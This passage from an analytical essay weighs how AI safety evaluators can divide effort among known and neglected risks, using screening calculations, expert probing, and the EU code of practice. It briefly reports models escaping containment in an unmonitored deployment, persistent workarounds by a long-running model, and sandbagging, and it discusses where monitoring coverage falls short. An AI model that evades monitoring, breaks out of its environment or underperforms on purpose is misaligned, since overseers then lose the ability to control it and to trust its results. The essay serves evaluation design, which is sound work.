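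| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone create such a threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

For each category, OpenAI promises to study how the harm could happen, invest in better tests and share summaries where feasible. A group of company leaders receives periodic reviews and decides whether to recommend changes. The framework doesn't set a budget for this work or an interval between reviews, so outsiders can't tell how much exploration the promise will lead to.

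The categories did point towards a real danger, since the way models escaped in the Hugging Face incident is close to what OpenAI means by undermining safeguards. But listing the risk didn't ensure that anyone was watching for it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the training of its leading models, which it considered riskiest, and had not covered every use of tools. This left out a model it had underestimated, which was the same mistake as always funding the domain with the highest current value.

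Random spot checks would have allowed some exploration with little overhead. OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% overhead, so monitoring a random 5% of the remaining jobs would add about 1% across them. If models tried to break out in 60 separate jobs, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those jobs. It would miss a single attempt 19 times in 20, so spot checks are useful for finding repeated behavior but can't replace full monitoring of dangerous work.

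By May 2026, after a year of research, OpenAI had defined a set of risk levels for loss of control that covered autonomy, deception and unauthorised action. It still described those levels as exploratory, except where they concerned AI self-improvement.

### Cheap screening across many domains

Screening for unlikely dangers needs a different test from the lenient screen described earlier, which 98% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones pass. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous in some neglected domain, and the losses are those in the release example. The full test isn't worth running at that prior. Passing the lenient screen raises the chance to 1.2%, but the full test is then worth less than 0.1 units, well below the 1 unit it takes to run.

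Passing a stricter screen raises the chance that a model is dangerous to 6.6%, because 70% of dangerous models pass it and only 5% of safe ones do. Running the full test on a model that passes is worth about 4 units. Only about 5% of models would need the full test, so after subtracting the cost of those tests, the screen is worth about 0.16 units per model and costs 0.05. It misses 30% of dangerous models, but without it the evaluator would miss all of them.

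False alarms also add up across domains. With ten neglected domains, a safe model would undergo an average of four full tests under the lenient screen and 0.5 under the strict one.

Most of the money goes into building the screens. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, so ten new ones would cost between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars. Testing outside the listed thresholds has been useful at least once, in Anthropic's hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview. But hacking was already a familiar worry, and a screen can detect only the dangers that someone thought to write questions about.

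### Open-ended probing by experts

Experts who investigate whatever looks strange can find things that no fixed set of questions covers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers, describes how security researchers, academics, civil society groups and members of affected communities look for unexpected behaviour and new routes to harm. The developer shares their findings with authorities where appropriate and uses them to improve later tests. A later version of the template (METR, 2025) kept open-ended testing.

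Loosely directed testing mainly takes expert time, and a short exercise can easily miss something. If a behaviour appears in one session out of 50, then 20 sessions have a 33% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance takes about 150 sessions. Such testing has still revealed problems that planned tests missed, such as the persistent workarounds OpenAI saw when staff tried its long-running model.

A company can also overlook a new finding after an expert has made it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how one developer lets outside testers choose their own methods, then has its own experts rate the severity of the results under its existing framework and write the reports. A finding that fits none of the framework's categories could get a low rating for that reason alone. The developer could reduce this risk by asking testers for a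 separate list of anything that worried them but didn't fit the categories.

A similar problem can arise when a company and its testers agree in advance on what to test. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began working with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026 to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Each works within an agreed scope, which helps it finish something useful but can keep it from investigating something unexpected. Letting assessors spend one day in five on anything they liked would be an easy way to add exploration, since they already have access.

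### The European duty to look further

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits every company that signs it to assessing four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each company must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include harm to public mental health, damage to the environment and concentration of power.

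If the company concludes that one of these is a systemic risk, it must test the model for that risk, including with open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. It must also set criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead with the model only if the risk meets them. The company therefore plans its response to a newly identified risk before anyone has a worrying result, which breaks the loop that can keep a risk untested.

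The weakness is that the company decides which risks belong on the final list, and each addition takes up its time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while some testers now get only days. So far, the duty seems to have had little effect on OpenAI's public list, since the company's Frontier Governance Framework covers only the four mandatory risks. OpenAI may have considered others and rejected them for good reasons. Publishing the rejected risks with a sentence on each would take little effort and let outsiders see whether the search was serious.

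The code also requires kinds of search that take less effort. Before designing tests, companies must gather evidence that isn't specific to one model, from sources such as incident databases, literature reviews and expert interviews. After release, they must monitor the model through methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and searches of known malware. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. These evaluators can look for problems that the company had no reason to investigate.

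Incident data are better evidence that a harm can happen than of how common it is. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI-generated scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but limited systematic data on how common or severe they were. A new type of incident is therefore a good reason to start testing, but a rise in reports could mean only that more people are reporting.

### Limits on speculative tests

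Almost any test might matter one day. An evaluator can always imagine a 1% chance that a result will improve some future decision by 100 units, which would give the test an expected value of 1 unit. If that argument is enough to justify a test, decision relevance no longer rules out any test, and funding goes to the evaluators who imagine the worst disasters.

If speculative work is capped at, say, 10% of the budget, its supporters have to compete with one another for that share, and concern about a hypothetical disaster can't displace a test that next month's release depends on. The percentage is a judgement, but an evaluator can check each year whether the speculative work has led to new tests, new safeguards or changed priorities, and adjust the cap accordingly.

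An end date keeps evaluators from continuing a fruitless project out of habit. Suppose a domain has a 10% chance of containing a danger, and each study has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. The chance of danger falls to 5.3% after one empty study, 2.7% after two and 1.4% after three, so each further study is worth roughly half as much as the one before. The evaluator should then stop until something changes, such as a large jump in capability or a relevant incident. Without such a trigger for resuming, the domain could go untested permanently.

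Supporters of a speculative test can also name a decision that it might one day inform. OpenAI does this in the "potential response" column of its table. For sandbagging, the future decision is how far to trust a low score, so better sandbagging tests could affect every other domain. Someone proposing to measure researchers' speed without AI could name the later decision on whether a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold. A baseline or a better test probably shouldn't get funding if nobody can name a plausible decision it would inform.

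Applying that rule to open-ended search would defeat the purpose of the search, since nobody can name the decision that an unknown danger will require. The cap and the end date are better controls in that case. The evaluator can still require testers to keep a short written record of what they tried, so that the next team doesn't repeat it.

### When to wait for evidence from use

Whether to test for a problem or wait for failures to reveal it depends on the expected loss from those failures. Suppose each failure causes a loss of 0.01 units and the developer would correct the problem after 20 of them. Waiting would lead to a loss of 0.2 units, so a test that costs 1 unit would be a waste even if it worked perfectly. If a single failure would cause a loss of 50 units and there was a 4% chance of one before anybody noticed the problem, the expected loss from waiting would be 2 units, and the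 same test would be worth running.

Waiting also makes sense when a harm depends on how people use a product over months. A test before release can show whether a model flatters people in a conversation, but it can't easily show whether they come to depend on the model.

A developer that chooses to wait still has to prepare. It needs logs that cover every route to the model, someone to read the reports, and a level of harm at which it will act. It also needs a baseline from before release. If 3% of users say after six months that they rely on the model for emotional support and see less of their friends, the developer can't tell whether the model caused this unless it knows how those users were living before.
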